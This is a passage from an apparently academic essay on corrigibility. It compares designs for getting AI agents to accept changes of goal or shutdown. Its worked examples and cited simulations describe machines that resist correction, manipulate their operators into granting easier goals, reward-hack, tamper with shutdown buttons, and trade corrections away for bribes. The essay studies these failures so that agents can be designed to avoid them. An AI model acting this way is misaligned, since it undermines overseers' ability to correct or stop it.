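If a staple is worth s utils and the weights are equal, switching is worth (500 + 500s)/2 utils and keeping the paperclip goal is worth 1000. The machine accepts the staple goal only if s is at least 3, and at exactly 3 it is indifferent. It will therefore refuse if its operators want staples instead of paperclips at the old rate of 1 util each.

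Giving the later self all the weight would lower the threshold only to 2, because a staple-maker assigns no value to the 500 paperclips already made. At equal weights, the threshold is 2 plus the ratio of past paperclips to items still to come, so the machine gets harder to correct the longer it has worked on the wrong goal. A new machine would accept 2 utils a staple, but one that had already made 5000 paperclips and had 500 items still to make would require 12.

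The trust condition is one of two conditions Goldstein gives for an averaging machine to let people change its goals. The machine must expect its operators to install the function they promised. If a failed attempt leaves the paperclip goal in place, very little trust is enough, because the machine loses nothing by trying. It needs more trust if failure could leave it worse off. Suppose a failed change would leave the machine idle, with a function that assigns 0 to everything. The average for that outcome is 250, so the machine should accept only if it is at least 30% confident of getting the staple goal (0.3 × 2750 + 0.7 × 250 = 1000). Goldstein suggests that operators could build trust by making reliable changes, explaining how they will make the next one, and showing that they benefit from it.

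The sweetening condition is that the operators can offer a sweeter function than the present one. They always can, because they lose nothing by raising the rate and the resulting staple-maker behaves the same. Goldstein suggests starting machines with fairly dull functions to leave room for improvement.

That room could run out quickly. If each correction comes when the machine has done as much work as it has left, each new rate must be at least three times the last, and ten corrections would bring the rate to 59,049 utils per item. This assumes that later selves give no weight to earlier ones. Goldstein assumes this too, because otherwise there would be a limit to how far humans could persuade the machine to change.

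The machine also has a reason to seek more easily satisfied utility functions when nobody has offered one. Suppose that, instead of making paperclips in its last working period, it could rewrite its own function to award 10 utils per paperclip. Its present self assigns this outcome 500 utils and its later self 5000, for an average of 2750, compared with 1000 for working normally. If only the operators can edit the function, the machine has the same reason to manipulate them into doing so. Goldstein calls both cases reward hacking. Pettigrew saw a similar problem for people. If they give all their selves equal weight, they should often pick whichever career would best mould their values to fit it.

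The zero-one rule would stop the machine from gaining just because somebody typed a bigger number, but the machine could still prefer goals that are easy to satisfy. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, keeping the paperclip goal is worth 0.6 to both the present and the later self. Switching is worth 0.5 to the present self and 1 to a successor that wants only a single staple. With equal weights, switching averages 0.75 and keeping the goal averages 0.6, so the machine switches. It would refuse only if its present self had more than 0.8 of the weight.

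Other designs can have the same fault. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is trying to learn which values are correct. It thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be the right thing to value, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it doesn't ask its programmers which is right, it will cause three deaths, which has an expected value of 1.5. If it already knows that they would say "cake", asking will lead it to bake one cake, which is worth only 1, so it doesn't ask. If cakes were the easier option, it would be keen to ask and might scheme to get the answer it wanted.

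To avoid this, Armstrong requires that no action change the agent's expected confidence that a set of values is correct, even given any other fact. An agent that meets this condition and can predict that the answer will be "cake" already values cake. He didn't know how to build such an agent in general.

Goldstein (2024) argued in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that if a machine's goal is to be shut down, its incentive to manipulate humans into shutting it down is not so serious. The machine may do harm along the way, but it stops once it succeeds. This argument doesn't apply to a machine that manipulates its operators into giving it a paperclip utility function that is easier to satisfy, because that machine will keep running afterwards.

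### Giving extreme goals less weight

Pettigrew suggests favouring selves closer to the present one, which also offers a remedy. He would measure the distance between each self's utility function and the present self's and, other things being equal, give a self less weight the greater that distance is. A more extreme later self would then assign bigger numbers but get less weight.

Goldstein uses the same idea to make sweetened functions less attractive. If the present self has weight α, the machine is indifferent to the staple goal when

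500α + 500s(1 − α) = 1000

which gives α = (s − 2)/(s − 1).

| Utils per staple | Later self's score for switching | Present weight that makes the machine indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | none |
| 2 | 1000 | 0 |
| 3 | 1500 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 5000 | 8/9 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 98/99 |

A larger weight on the present self makes the machine refuse the change, and a smaller one gives it a reason to seek the change. At 1 util per staple, both selves assign 500 to switching, so no weights can raise the average to 1000. The penalty can therefore make a goal with more utils per staple less attractive, but it can't make the machine accept one with only 1 util per staple.

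The weights needed for indifference depend on the offer as well as the distance between the functions. If the machine could make 2000 staples instead of 500, at the same 10 utils each, the present self would need a weight of 38/39. A fixed rule that converts distance into weight would therefore fail to make the machine indifferent in most decisions. Someone, or the machine itself, would have to calculate new weights for each offer.

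Even with the right weights, a small change can alter the machine's choice. At a present weight of exactly 8/9, it has no reason to resist the 10-util staple goal, but it would refuse if accepting meant losing a single paperclip. If we lower the present weight to 0.88, the switch is worth 1040 utils, so the machine will accept a small loss to get it. It will also have a reason to bring the switch about by any means with an expected loss of less than 40 utils.

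### Utility indifference

Goldstein took the idea of balancing the weights from a 2015 paper on shutdown buttons by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, also called *Corrigibility*. It considered an agent with a normal utility function and a second function, which takes over when someone presses a button, that values being shut down. The paper set out five conditions for a satisfactory design:

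- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
- Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An agent that values shutdown too little will protect itself from the shutdown button, and one that values it too much will try to get people to press the button. Utility indifference adds a compensating term so that the agent does equally well whether or not the button is pressed. *Corrigibility* concluded that no proposal had yet been shown to satisfy all of the paper's conditions, and its abstract called the problem "wide-open".

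Armstrong extended the method from shutdown to changes of goal. When a machine replaces function u with function v, its overall utility becomes

U = v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails) + C

where E stands for an expected value and C is a constant left over from earlier changes. The machine loses what it expects to gain from the new function and receives what it would have expected from the old one. To give "the change fails" a meaning, Armstrong has the signal pass through a random process that almost always lets it through but could block it for good.

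With a staple function that gives 10 utils per staple, the paperclip machine would expect 5000 utils. The formula subtracts this 5000 and adds the 1000 the machine would have got by remaining a paperclip-maker. At 1 util per staple, the formula subtracts 500 and adds the same 1000. The machine expects 1000 in either case, so it is indifferent to the switch whether the new function gives 10 utils per staple or 1.

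The method also needs no common scale. If we multiply the staple function v by ten, its expected value also grows tenfold, and the two still cancel on average. The machine's choices after the change don't depend on the scale either, because by then only staples matter to it. Armstrong proved that such a machine pursues u until the change and v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

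Goldstein had described indifference as a piecemeal approach that worked for shutdown but needed new adjustments for each new goal. He accepted that shutdown might be enough, since people could edit a machine while it was off, but gave three reasons for wanting more. A machine that expected a temporary shutdown might hide its utility function first. Engineers might learn something by questioning a machine while they changed its goals. And turning off a machine that ran a hospital or a power grid could do too much harm.

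These reasons support a method that can change arbitrary goals, but Armstrong's formula already covers a sequence of them. Koen Holtman pointed out in a comment on the draft that the limitation applies to the mathematics of the 2015 paper, not to indifference methods in general. He also noted that the paper proved that its design gave the agent an incentive to manage the news about its future, whereas Goldstein had described this as only a worry. Goldstein replied that he would correct his descriptions in the final draft.

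Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, had built one such method. He simulated an agent that ran a car factory. The agent lobbied people to delay a change of goal when the new goal gave too little reward, and to hasten it when the new goal gave too much. Holtman removed this incentive with a correction that the agent computes when someone presses the button. The correction adds the value the agent could have expected under its old reward function and subtracts the value it can expect under the new one. He proved that, with a further correction, the agent meets all five of the 2015 conditions, and a sixth of his own, in a large class of simulated worlds.

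His simulations also show that small incentives can change an indifferent agent's behavior. The agent left the button alone if interfering with it would reduce car production during that step by 1%, but pressed or disabled it if doing so would raise production by 1%. When an intruder offered the agent free cars to delete the correction, it turned down four and accepted six. Holtman raised this threshold to about 5000 cars by adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. He warned that a very large penalty could lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protection against remote dangers, such as meteorites.

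The LessWrong page *Utility indifference* describes a version of the compensating term that adds the most utility the agent could have expected under the old function and subtracts the most it can expect under the new one. The page says people now think this version is flawed because of an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, and it advises suspicion of any design that puts a minus sign in front of a utility function. An agent may be able to gain from anything that lowers the subtracted estimate without lowering the utility it later achieves.

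### Counting later selves only when the change is easy

Goldstein's other remedy is to apply the aggregate function only to acts that take the machine little effort. He compares this to wanting to dance without having to take weekly classes. Operators can then make it easy for the machine to change its goal when they want it to, and difficult when they don't.

If rewriting its own utility function would take the machine the whole working period, only the present function counts. That function assigns 500 to the rewrite and 1000 to making paperclips, so the machine makes paperclips. If the operators offer to make the same change for it, accepting takes almost no effort. The present self then assigns 1000 to the result and the later self assigns 10,000. The average is 5500, so the machine accepts.

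Goldstein measures effort for each act, not for each outcome. If a machine brought about a new goal as a side effect of something else, it would be hard to say how much effort had gone into each. He suggests that the present utility function could count for more as effort increases, which would avoid a sudden jump at the boundary between low and high effort.

This penalty discourages hard work to obtain a new goal, but not hard work to keep the old one. Suppose the operators offer the staple goal at 1 util per staple, and the machine could resist the change but would lose 100 paperclips by doing so. Accepting is easy and is worth 500 on average. Resisting is hard, so the machine scores it by its present function and gets 900. Since 900 is higher than 500, the machine resists.

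Goldstein worries about what he calls low-grade manipulation, in which the machine takes many easy actions that each make a better goal slightly more likely. Suppose a flattering remark takes as long as making one paperclip and raises the chance of the 10-util staple offer by one percentage point. At equal weights, the offer is worth 1750 utils more than carrying on, so the remark gains 17.5 utils on average and loses about 1.

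He proposes combining the two remedies. With a present weight of 0.88, the remark gains the machine only 0.4 utils, which no longer makes up for what it loses by making the remark. But the machine could still gain from a remark that raised the chance by five points, or from choosing the more persuasive of two equally quick ways to word a report. Perfectly balanced weights would remove this incentive, along with the machine's reason to accept the offer.

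A machine might also search for manipulations that fall just below the effort threshold. Goldstein replies that searching takes effort too, so the penalty also discourages it. This is a good reply if each manipulation requires its own search, but a weaker one if the machine comes across a reusable method during ordinary work.

The proposal also needs a way to measure effort. When Holtman asked for one, Goldstein suggested either the amount of computation an act uses or the number of basic actions in it, and admitted both ideas were sketchy. Computation seems a poor guide to manipulation, because a lie may take no more of it than the truth, while helping engineers test a new goal for several days could take a great deal. Goldstein also concedes the penalty won't work on a machine that can rewrite its own function with little effort.

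### The corrigibility transformation

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (October 2025 version) instead has the machine evaluate its actions as if its goal would stay the same, and gives it a small bonus for accepting changes to that goal. The method first lets the machine choose, along with each action, whether to accept or reject any change of goal that arrives through the proper channels. A machine with its original goal would then have no reason to use resources to block its operators, since it could reject the change without penalty.

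The transformation replaces the machine's original reward with a new one:

new reward = Q(action, reject changes) + δ if the machine accepts changes

Q is the total reward the machine predicts under its original goal if it takes the action and uses its veto. The machine receives Q as its reward whether or not it uses the veto, plus a small positive bonus δ if it doesn't. It picks the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores later rewards, because Q already accounts for the future.

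Suppose the paperclip machine could barricade its laboratory at a cost of 10 paperclips, and δ is 1. Its options then have these rewards.

| | Reject changes | Accept changes |
|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 1000 | 1001 |
| Barricade the laboratory and make paperclips | 990 | 991 |

The machine makes paperclips and accepts changes. The staple function doesn't appear in the calculation, so the machine needs no common scale and gains nothing from being offered a function that would yield more utility. It also has no reason to ask for changes, because it receives the bonus for being willing to accept one even if none arrives.

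Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions for achieving it would stay the same in a world where the proper signals couldn't change it. The transformation provably turns any goal that doesn't include preventing updates for its own sake into a corrigible one. The transformed machine performs as well as the original until a signal arrives, provided the rest of the world doesn't treat it differently because of its new goal.

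Two experiments in small simulated grids tested whether agents could learn this behaviour. In one, an agent had to cross a tile that had a 90% chance of shutting it down, unless it ignored the shutdown signal or first pressed a button to disable the tile. Hudson trained each design 64 times. The transformed agent accepted shutdown in 92% of runs and an ordinary agent in 8%. Rewarding an ordinary agent four times as much for shutting down as for reaching its destination raised its rate only to 9%. An agent with no veto usually pressed the button first.

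In the other experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. An agent that picked unripe fruit under supervision usually received a signal to switch to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted the change 95 to 98% of the time, depending on how much fruit there was, while an ordinary agent accepted it about 5% of the time. An agent with a large reward for changing accepted 96% of the time when fruit was plentiful but 74% when it was scarce.

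The large reward should give an agent an incentive to seek out changes, as sweetening does for Goldstein's machine. Hudson reports in the main text that this agent often ignored ripe fruit to look for supervised fruit, but reports in the appendix that it didn't. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether such rewards lead agents to seek changes in practice.

Applying the method to a powerful machine would also require giving it a veto over changes. The machine would have to be able to predict what using the veto would do, and still choose not to use it. If it could block changes in some other way without giving anything up, the transformation would give it no reason to refrain. Hudson hasn't tested the method on large language models, and notes that a machine could do permanent damage before anyone corrected it. An extended version covers new agents that the machine creates,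 but it requires a clear account of what counts as a new agent.

A machine that ignores its future goals may also ruin its chances of achieving them. Armstrong acknowledges that his indifferent machine would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. Suppose the paperclip machine will soon have the 10-util staple goal, and could make one extra paperclip by using up all the wire it will need for its 500 staples. Armstrong's and Hudson's machines would both make the paperclip. An averaging machine with a present weight of 8/9 would save the wire, because losing the staples would lower its weighted average by about 556 utils, while the paperclip would raise it by less than one.

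## Is this still expected-utility maximisation?

Goldstein said that an averaging machine is an ordinary utility maximiser whose utility function is the aggregate one. A short argument proves this for the machine without its penalties. An outcome is an act together with a state, and it specifies what the machine does, how the world goes, and which utility function the machine has at each time.

1. The aggregate utility function gives each outcome a single number.
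2. Each option is a lottery over outcomes, and the machine ranks lotteries by the expected value of that number.
3. Expected values are linear in probabilities. If one lottery is worth 1000 and another 2000, a fair coin toss between them is worth 1500.
4. Any ranking of this kind satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

The last step is easy to check. Completeness and transitivity hold because any two numbers can be compared, and the order of numbers is transitive. Continuity holds because any number between two others is a weighted average of them. Independence holds because mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, shrinks the gap between their values but doesn't change which is higher.

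We can even write the function down without any reference to selves. If the world ends up with n paperclips and m staples, and the two selves have equal weight, then

U_G = n, if the machine keeps the paperclip goal

U_G = n/2 + 5m, if it switches to the 10-util staple goal

Pettigrew thinks such axioms are requirements of coherence on any preference ordering, whether an individual's or a group's, so it matters to him that his rule meets them. A theory that departs from expected utility has to give up step 3. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which he discusses as an alternative, a cautious agent raises the probabilities of bad outcomes and lowers those of good ones before averaging. Averaging over selves changes the numbers that go into the expectation, but not how the expectation is calculated.

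### What an outcome has to include

The argument fails if outcomes are defined only by the numbers of paperclips and staples. Suppose the operators own a second machine that can make staples. In one outcome, our machine keeps its paperclip goal and does nothing in its last working period, while the second machine makes 500 staples. In another, our machine switches goals and makes the 500 staples itself. Both outcomes contain 500 paperclips and 500 staples, but U_G is 500 for the first and 2750 for the second.

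The machine would give up 100 paperclips to move from the first outcome to the second, since that would still be worth 400/2 + 2500 = 2700. An observer who counted only the items would conclude that it was giving up paperclips for nothing. No function of the items alone can represent this preference, because it would have to assign the same items two different values. The preference makes sense once we include the machine's later goal, because the averaging machine has preferences about which goals it has as well as about what it makes.

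The outcome must also include the act, because Goldstein gives a lower score to remaining a paperclip-maker after a failed attempt to switch. For the machine whose acts work nine times in ten, his aggregate values are 925 for trying to keep the goal and 2525 for trying to switch.

### Weights that change with the odds

The argument also requires each self's weight to depend on the outcome but not on the outcome's probability. Giving a self less weight because it probably won't exist would count that fact twice, since the expectation already multiplies its state by a low probability.

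Suppose a machine has a probability p of switching to the 10-util staple goal and otherwise keeps its present one. If it gives the staple-maker a weight of p/2, the average in the staple state is 500 + 2250p, and the whole gamble is worth

p(500 + 2250p) + 1000(1 − p) = 1000 − 500p + 2250p²

Switching for certain is worth 2750, as before, and keeping the goal for certain is worth 1000, but a 20% chance of switching is worth only 990. The machine therefore prefers switching to not switching, yet would turn down a 20% chance of switching even if it had to give up nothing to get it. These preferences violate independence, so no utility function over these outcomes can represent them.

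Pettigrew's weights don't have this fault, because he attaches each one to a self in a particular state. He can also reduce a self's weight when its utility function is very different from the present self's, since the state includes both functions.

The case of Goldstein's indifference weights is harder, because probabilities appear in his formula. He proved that the machine is indifferent between trying to keep its goal and trying to switch if and only if the present self's weight in the staple state is

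α = (X − c)/(b − c)

Here b and c are the scores that the present function and the staple function give to the staple state. X is the present function's score for the paperclip state, a, multiplied by a ratio of probabilities:

X = a × [P(keeps | tries to keep) − P(keeps | tries to switch)] / [P(switches | tries to switch) − P(switches | tries to keep)]

The theorem assumes that an act affects these scores only by changing which state comes about. If there are only two states, the probabilities cancel. For a machine whose acts work nine times in ten, the factor 0.9 − 0.1 appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so X equals a. The weight is therefore still 8/9 however reliable the machine's acts are, provided they make some difference.

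When there is a third state, the probabilities no longer cancel, and the same outcome can have different utilities depending on how likely it is. Suppose an attempt to switch may leave the machine idle, which is worth 250. If the attempt is certain to succeed, a present weight of 8/9 makes the staple outcome worth 1000 and the machine is indifferent. If the attempt has only a 50% chance of success, the staple outcome must be worth 1750 for the machine to be indifferent, so the present weight has to fall to about 0.72.

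A machine that recalculated its weights in this way would violate independence. It is indifferent between keeping its goal and switching for certain, so independence requires it to be indifferent between a coin toss between keeping its goal and idleness, and a coin toss between switching and idleness. But it considers the second coin toss as good as keeping its goal for certain, and the first is obviously worse than that.

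The designers therefore have to choose between a single utility function and indifference to risky changes. If they calculate a weight of 8/9 once and keep it fixed, the machine has a single utility function but will refuse the risky change, which is worth only 0.5 × 1000 + 0.5 × 250 = 625. If the machine recalculates the weight for every offer, it stays indifferent to risky changes but no longer has one utility function across its decisions. It still maximises an expectation within each decision, because the weights are constant there. Armstrong's indifference formula raises the same issue, since it adds and subtracts expected values.

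### Effort as part of the outcome

The effort penalty looks like a worse problem for the argument, because the machine evaluates easy acts by one function and hard acts by another. But outcomes already include acts, so we can combine the two into a single function:

U_E(A & s) = U_G(A & s), if act A takes less effort than the threshold

U_E(A & s) = U(A & s), otherwise

where U is the present utility function. The expected value of U_E is exactly the quantity that Goldstein wants the machine to maximise. It is also a weighted average of the usual kind, in which the present self has all the weight whenever the act is hard. His smoother version, in which the present function counts for more as effort increases, fits in the same way.

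This works only if the outcome includes the effort spent. Two machines might both end up with 500 paperclips, 500 staples and the staple goal, one because it accepted an offer and the other because it spent a long time manipulating its operators. Under the penalty, the first outcome is worth 2750 and the second 500.

Another difficulty arises when the machine doesn't know in advance how hard an act will be. Suppose the threshold is 10 units of effort, and talking the operators into the staple goal could take either 2 units or 20. If the penalty depends on the effort the machine actually uses, a 50% chance of each is worth 0.5 × 2750 + 0.5 × 500 = 1625, and the axioms hold. If the machine instead compares its expected effort with the threshold, the same odds give an expected effort of 11 units, so the attempt counts as hard and is worth 500. Raising the chance of the easy case to 60% lowers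 the expected effort to 9.2 units, and the attempt is then worth 2750, as much as one certain to be easy. This rule violates both continuity and independence.

Goldstein gives each act a single effort score and doesn't discuss uncertainty about it. A machine that has to decide before it acts would most naturally use an estimate of the score, so its designers would have to take care to apply the penalty to each outcome separately.

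### Harsanyi's theorem

An averaging machine can therefore satisfy the axioms, but this doesn't show that an agent with several selves ought to average their utilities. A theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955 seems to supply the missing argument. Suppose that each member of a group satisfies the axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant. If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever every member does, no weight needs to be negative.

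The proof lists each member's expected utility for any given lottery. Two lotteries with the same list must have the same value for the group, so the group's value depends only on the list. Mixing two lotteries mixes their lists and their values for the group in the same proportions. Only a weighted sum of the listed utilities, plus a constant, behaves this way.

This would be a better foundation for the averaging rule than the argument from minimal mutilation, because it doesn't require a measure of the distance between two selves' attitudes. Differences of belief, which are a problem for Harsanyi's theorem in real groups, wouldn't be one here, since the rule uses only the agent's present credences.

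The theorem assumes a fixed group. Pettigrew points out that an agent's choices lead to different groups, which share their past and present selves but contain different future ones. We could try to keep the group fixed by including every possible self, but then the averaging machine violates the indifference condition. In the earlier example, both outcomes have 500 paperclips and 500 staples, but a second machine makes the staples in one and our machine makes them in the other. The present self and a later paperclip-maker each score both outcomes at 500, and a staple-maker scores both at 5000. Every possible self is indifferent, but the aggregate is 500 for one outcome and 2750 for the other.

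The theorem still applies to any set of outcomes that contain the same selves. One such set is all the outcomes in which the machine becomes a 10-util staple-maker. If its preferences among them satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, its utility for them must be a weighted sum of the paperclip function and the staple function, plus a constant. The same is true, separately, of the outcomes in which it stays a paperclip-maker. But the two sums can have different constants, and changing one constant can reverse the machine's choice between keeping its goal and switching, just as moving the zero of the staple function's scale did.

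Harsanyi's conditions support a weighted sum whenever the machine's choice doesn't affect who its future selves are, but they don't settle the comparison that decides whether it should change its goal. Pettigrew's rule settles that comparison by making the weights in every state sum to one and adding no constant. These are extra assumptions, and they are only as justified as the common scale used for the selves' utilities.

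### Does everything maximise some utility function?

The argument succeeded because we included the machine's goals and effort in our descriptions of the outcomes. A critic could reply that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, so Goldstein's answer is trivially true.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes the dispute behind this objection in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that an agent with preferences about future states of the world must act like a utility maximiser or do worse by its own standards. One of his examples was a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back. Byrnes points out that the customer is wasting money only if the pizza is what they care about. If they enjoy making the waiter run back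 and forth to the kitchen, they are paying a few cents for entertainment.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah had made the general point in 2018. If an agent's preferences are about whole histories of the universe, any behaviour could be the best way to satisfy them. We can always construct a suitable utility function, even for a falling rock, by giving 1 to each history in which the agent or object does what it actually does and 0 to every other history.

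The same trick would make the machine that recalculates its weights count as an expected-utility maximiser, if we included in each outcome the probability it had beforehand. "Switched after a 50% chance" would then be one outcome, worth 1750, and "switched for certain" would be another, worth 1000. If we allow this, the condition on weights doesn't exclude anything.

We therefore need some limit on when two outcomes count as different. John Broome proposed one in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences are circular unless staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from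 staying at home after turning down Rome. Broome holds that we should distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Whether Maurice is irrational then depends on whether it is reasonable for him to care about cowardice.

By this test, it seems fair to include an agent's goals in the outcome. It matters to Aneri whether she will have the values that suit her job, and anyone who accepts Pettigrew's rule already thinks such facts matter. The case for including effort is less clear. We have good reason to care whether a machine got its new goal from a free offer or by manipulating someone, but the amount of computation it used is only a rough sign of which happened.

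Prior probabilities sometimes matter too. If two patients need the same kidney, the one who loses a fair lottery has less to complain about than one who never had a chance. But nothing like fairness explains why a change of goal should be worth 750 utils more when it might have failed. The difference is there only to keep the machine indifferent, so I don't think we should call this machine an expected-utility maximiser.

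Broome's test concerns what it is rational to care about, but engineers could build a machine that cares about something pointless. If we only want to predict what a machine will do, it is enough to decide what the outcomes are before we look at its choices. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes this point with an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. We can expect a sufficiently advanced version of this agent to notice the waste and stop if its preferences are about flavours, but not if they are about sequences of trades. A coherence argument therefore gives no predictions until we specify what the agent's preferences are about.

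### What the utility function predicts

The aggregate function passes this weaker test easily. Its inputs are the numbers of paperclips and staples, the machine's goals, and perhaps the effort it used, all of which we can list before the machine chooses anything. The function then gives definite predictions about which trades the machine would make. With equal weights, it would destroy all 500 paperclips it has made to get the 10-util staple goal, because 500 staples alone would be worth 2500. With a present weight of 0.88, it would give up at most 45 paperclips for the same change. Shah's constructed function can't be used to make such predictions, because we need to know the agent's behaviour before we can write the function down.

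The answer also matters for safety. An agent that satisfies the axioms and prefers one outcome to another will give up something to make the preferred outcome more likely. Thornley wants to avoid this for shutdown by dropping completeness. His agent would have no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown, so it wouldn't give up anything to influence the timing. Goldstein's machine assigns a utility to every outcome, including every change of goal, so it will give up something to influence any change to which it isn't exactly indifferent.

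Byrnes instead takes the dispute as a sign that corrigibility fits badly with preferences that are only about future states. His sketch of a corrigible paperclip-maker scores each plan on whether there will end up being lots of paperclips and on whether humans will remain in control, then combines the two scores, perhaps by a weighted average. The second score can't be a ranking of final states, because an agent that cared only about humans ending up in control could take power from them now and hand it back later. He accepts that a machine that also cared about humans remaining in control would make fewer paperclips than one that cared only about paperclips.

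One commenter objected that the proposal was too abstract to assess until somebody wrote "the humans remain in control" as a mathematical function. Another noted that earlier work on corrigibility had never been limited to final states. For example, the 2015 paper on shutdown buttons defined utility over an action, an observation and a second action, which were the complete history in its example.

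The aggregate function without the effort penalty can still be defined over final states alone, as long as these include the machine's goals. The penalty lets two identical final states differ in value depending on how the machine reached them. It resembles Byrnes's second score in this respect. Goldstein has at least written the function down, although he has no good measure of effort to put into it.

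At any one time, a machine with both penalties can therefore maximise the expected value of a single utility function, U_E, if its weights depend only on what the outcomes contain and the penalty depends on the effort it actually uses. A machine that recalculates its weights to stay indifferent to every risky offer is not maximising expected utility. The argument here does not settle whether a machine will have the same utility function tomorrow.

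A constructivist would add that U_E is the machine's utility function, since utilities only summarise preferences. For a realist like Pettigrew, the machine also has its local utility functions, which really change. Goldstein was right to call this part of the question verbal.

But it makes a practical difference that the machine judges every proposed change by a fixed standard, because it will defend that standard. Suppose the operators decide that equal weights were a mistake, and want to raise the present self's weight to 0.95 before the 10-util staple goal becomes available. With that weight, the machine would turn the staple goal down and end up with 1000 paperclips. Under its current function, that outcome is worth 1000 and switching to the staple goal is worth 2750, so it has the same kind of reason to resist the new weights as the original machine had to resist the staple goal.

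## Does the agent stay consistent over time?

An averaging machine can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in every decision and still reverse its own plans, because its weights depend on which self is the present one, and that changes over time.

Suppose the paperclip machine is about to switch to the 10-util staple goal. After the switch, it could spend its last working period making either 500 staples, or 480 staples and 250 paperclips. The 500 paperclips it has already made add the same amount to both plans, so we can leave them out.

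| | Paperclip function | Staple function | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 staples | 0 | 5000 | 2500 |
| 480 staples and 250 paperclips | 250 | 4800 | 2525 |

Before the switch, the machine prefers the mixed plan. Goldstein assumes that later selves give no weight to earlier ones, so after the switch only the staple function counts, and the machine prefers to make 500 staples. Each ranking satisfies the axioms, and the machine learns nothing new about what it can make between the two.

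Pettigrew describes the same reversal in Aneri. A few days into her police training, her values haven't yet adapted to the job. She gives her present self the most weight, so she prefers a future with some autonomy at work. Once her values have adapted, she still gives her present self the most weight, but that self now prefers less autonomy.

Neither reversal would happen if each self kept the same weight no matter which self was choosing. After the switch, the machine would still give half the weight to its paperclip self and would still prefer the mixed plan. An agent that always uses the same utility function over complete histories, and updates its beliefs on evidence, will switch from the plan it ranked best to one it ranked lower only if it learns something. But a machine with permanent weights would always keep its old goals. It would give up a staple whenever it could get more than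 ten paperclips for it, even though the operators replaced the paperclip goal because it was a mistake.

### Discounting and exploitation

Economists have studied such reversals in people who care less about a pleasure the later it comes. Pettigrew uses the example of someone who values only chocolate, and who must eat it on the day she gets it. At time t, her discount function D_t(t′) gives the number of blocks at t that she values as much as one block at a later time t′. If she would swap two blocks tomorrow for one today, tomorrow's discount is 0.5. Three conditions on these functions are important here:

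- Stationarity: the discount depends only on how far ahead the chocolate is, and not on today's date. D_t(t + a) is the same for every t.
- Delay consistency: seen from any one time, an extra delay of a given length always lowers the value by the same proportion. D_t(t₁ + a)/D_t(t₁) is the same for every t₁.
- Time consistency: the relative value of chocolate on two fixed dates doesn't change as those dates get closer. D_t(t₁ + a)/D_t(t₁) is the same for every t before t₁.

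Someone who satisfies stationarity and either of the other two conditions must discount exponentially, multiplying an outcome's value by the same number β for each day of delay. Pettigrew credits Strotz with showing in 1955 that anyone who violates time consistency is exploitable, meaning that some pair of offers will lead her to choose an outcome worse than another she could have had.

Suppose that on Monday she values a gram of Saturday's chocolate at 90% of a gram of Friday's, but by Thursday at only 50%. We can offer her three plans and measure each plan's value in grams of Friday's chocolate.

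| | Friday | Saturday | Value on Monday | Value on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 g | 100 g | 190 | 150 |
| Plan B | 55 g | 160 g | 199 | 135 |
| Plan C | 95 g | 90 g | 176 | 140 |

If she has plan A on Monday, she will swap it for B. If we offer her C on Thursday, she will swap B for C. She then gets less chocolate on both days than if she had kept A.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed used this result to criticise Derek Parfit, who thought it reasonable to care less about later selves with whom we share fewer memories, beliefs and traits. Pettigrew sets out Ahmed's argument in four premises:

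1. Rationality requires stationarity.
2. Anyone who discounts in Parfit's way violates delay consistency.
3. Anyone who satisfies stationarity and violates delay consistency is exploitable.
4. Anyone who is exploitable is irrational.

Anyone who discounts in Parfit's way is therefore irrational, either for violating stationarity or for being exploitable. Ahmed defends the first premise by asking why the length of someone's past should affect how much they now care about their future. The second depends on how memories fade. Most of what is on my mind now will be gone in an hour, so I am much less connected to myself in an hour than to myself in a minute. But I am almost as connected to myself a year and 59 minutes from now as to myself in a year, because only lasting memories and traits will connect me to either. The third premise is Strotz's result.

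Pettigrew rejects the first premise. Someone whose first child was born today is more strongly connected to tomorrow's self than she would be after an ordinary day, so she can reasonably discount tomorrow less. But he accepts that a person whose days are all alike could satisfy stationarity while discounting in Parfit's way. The other premises would then imply that she is irrational, so he also has to reject the fourth.

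That premise matters beyond Parfit's view, because any change of preference can make a person exploitable. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a friend has spare tickets for two musicals, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning I prefer *Hamilton*, so I pay a little for that ticket, although the other is free. In the afternoon I prefer *In the Heights*, so I pay again to switch. I have then paid twice to end up with a ticket I could have had for free. If this makes me irrational, the averaging rule will often make people irrational too.

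### Is it irrational to be exploitable?

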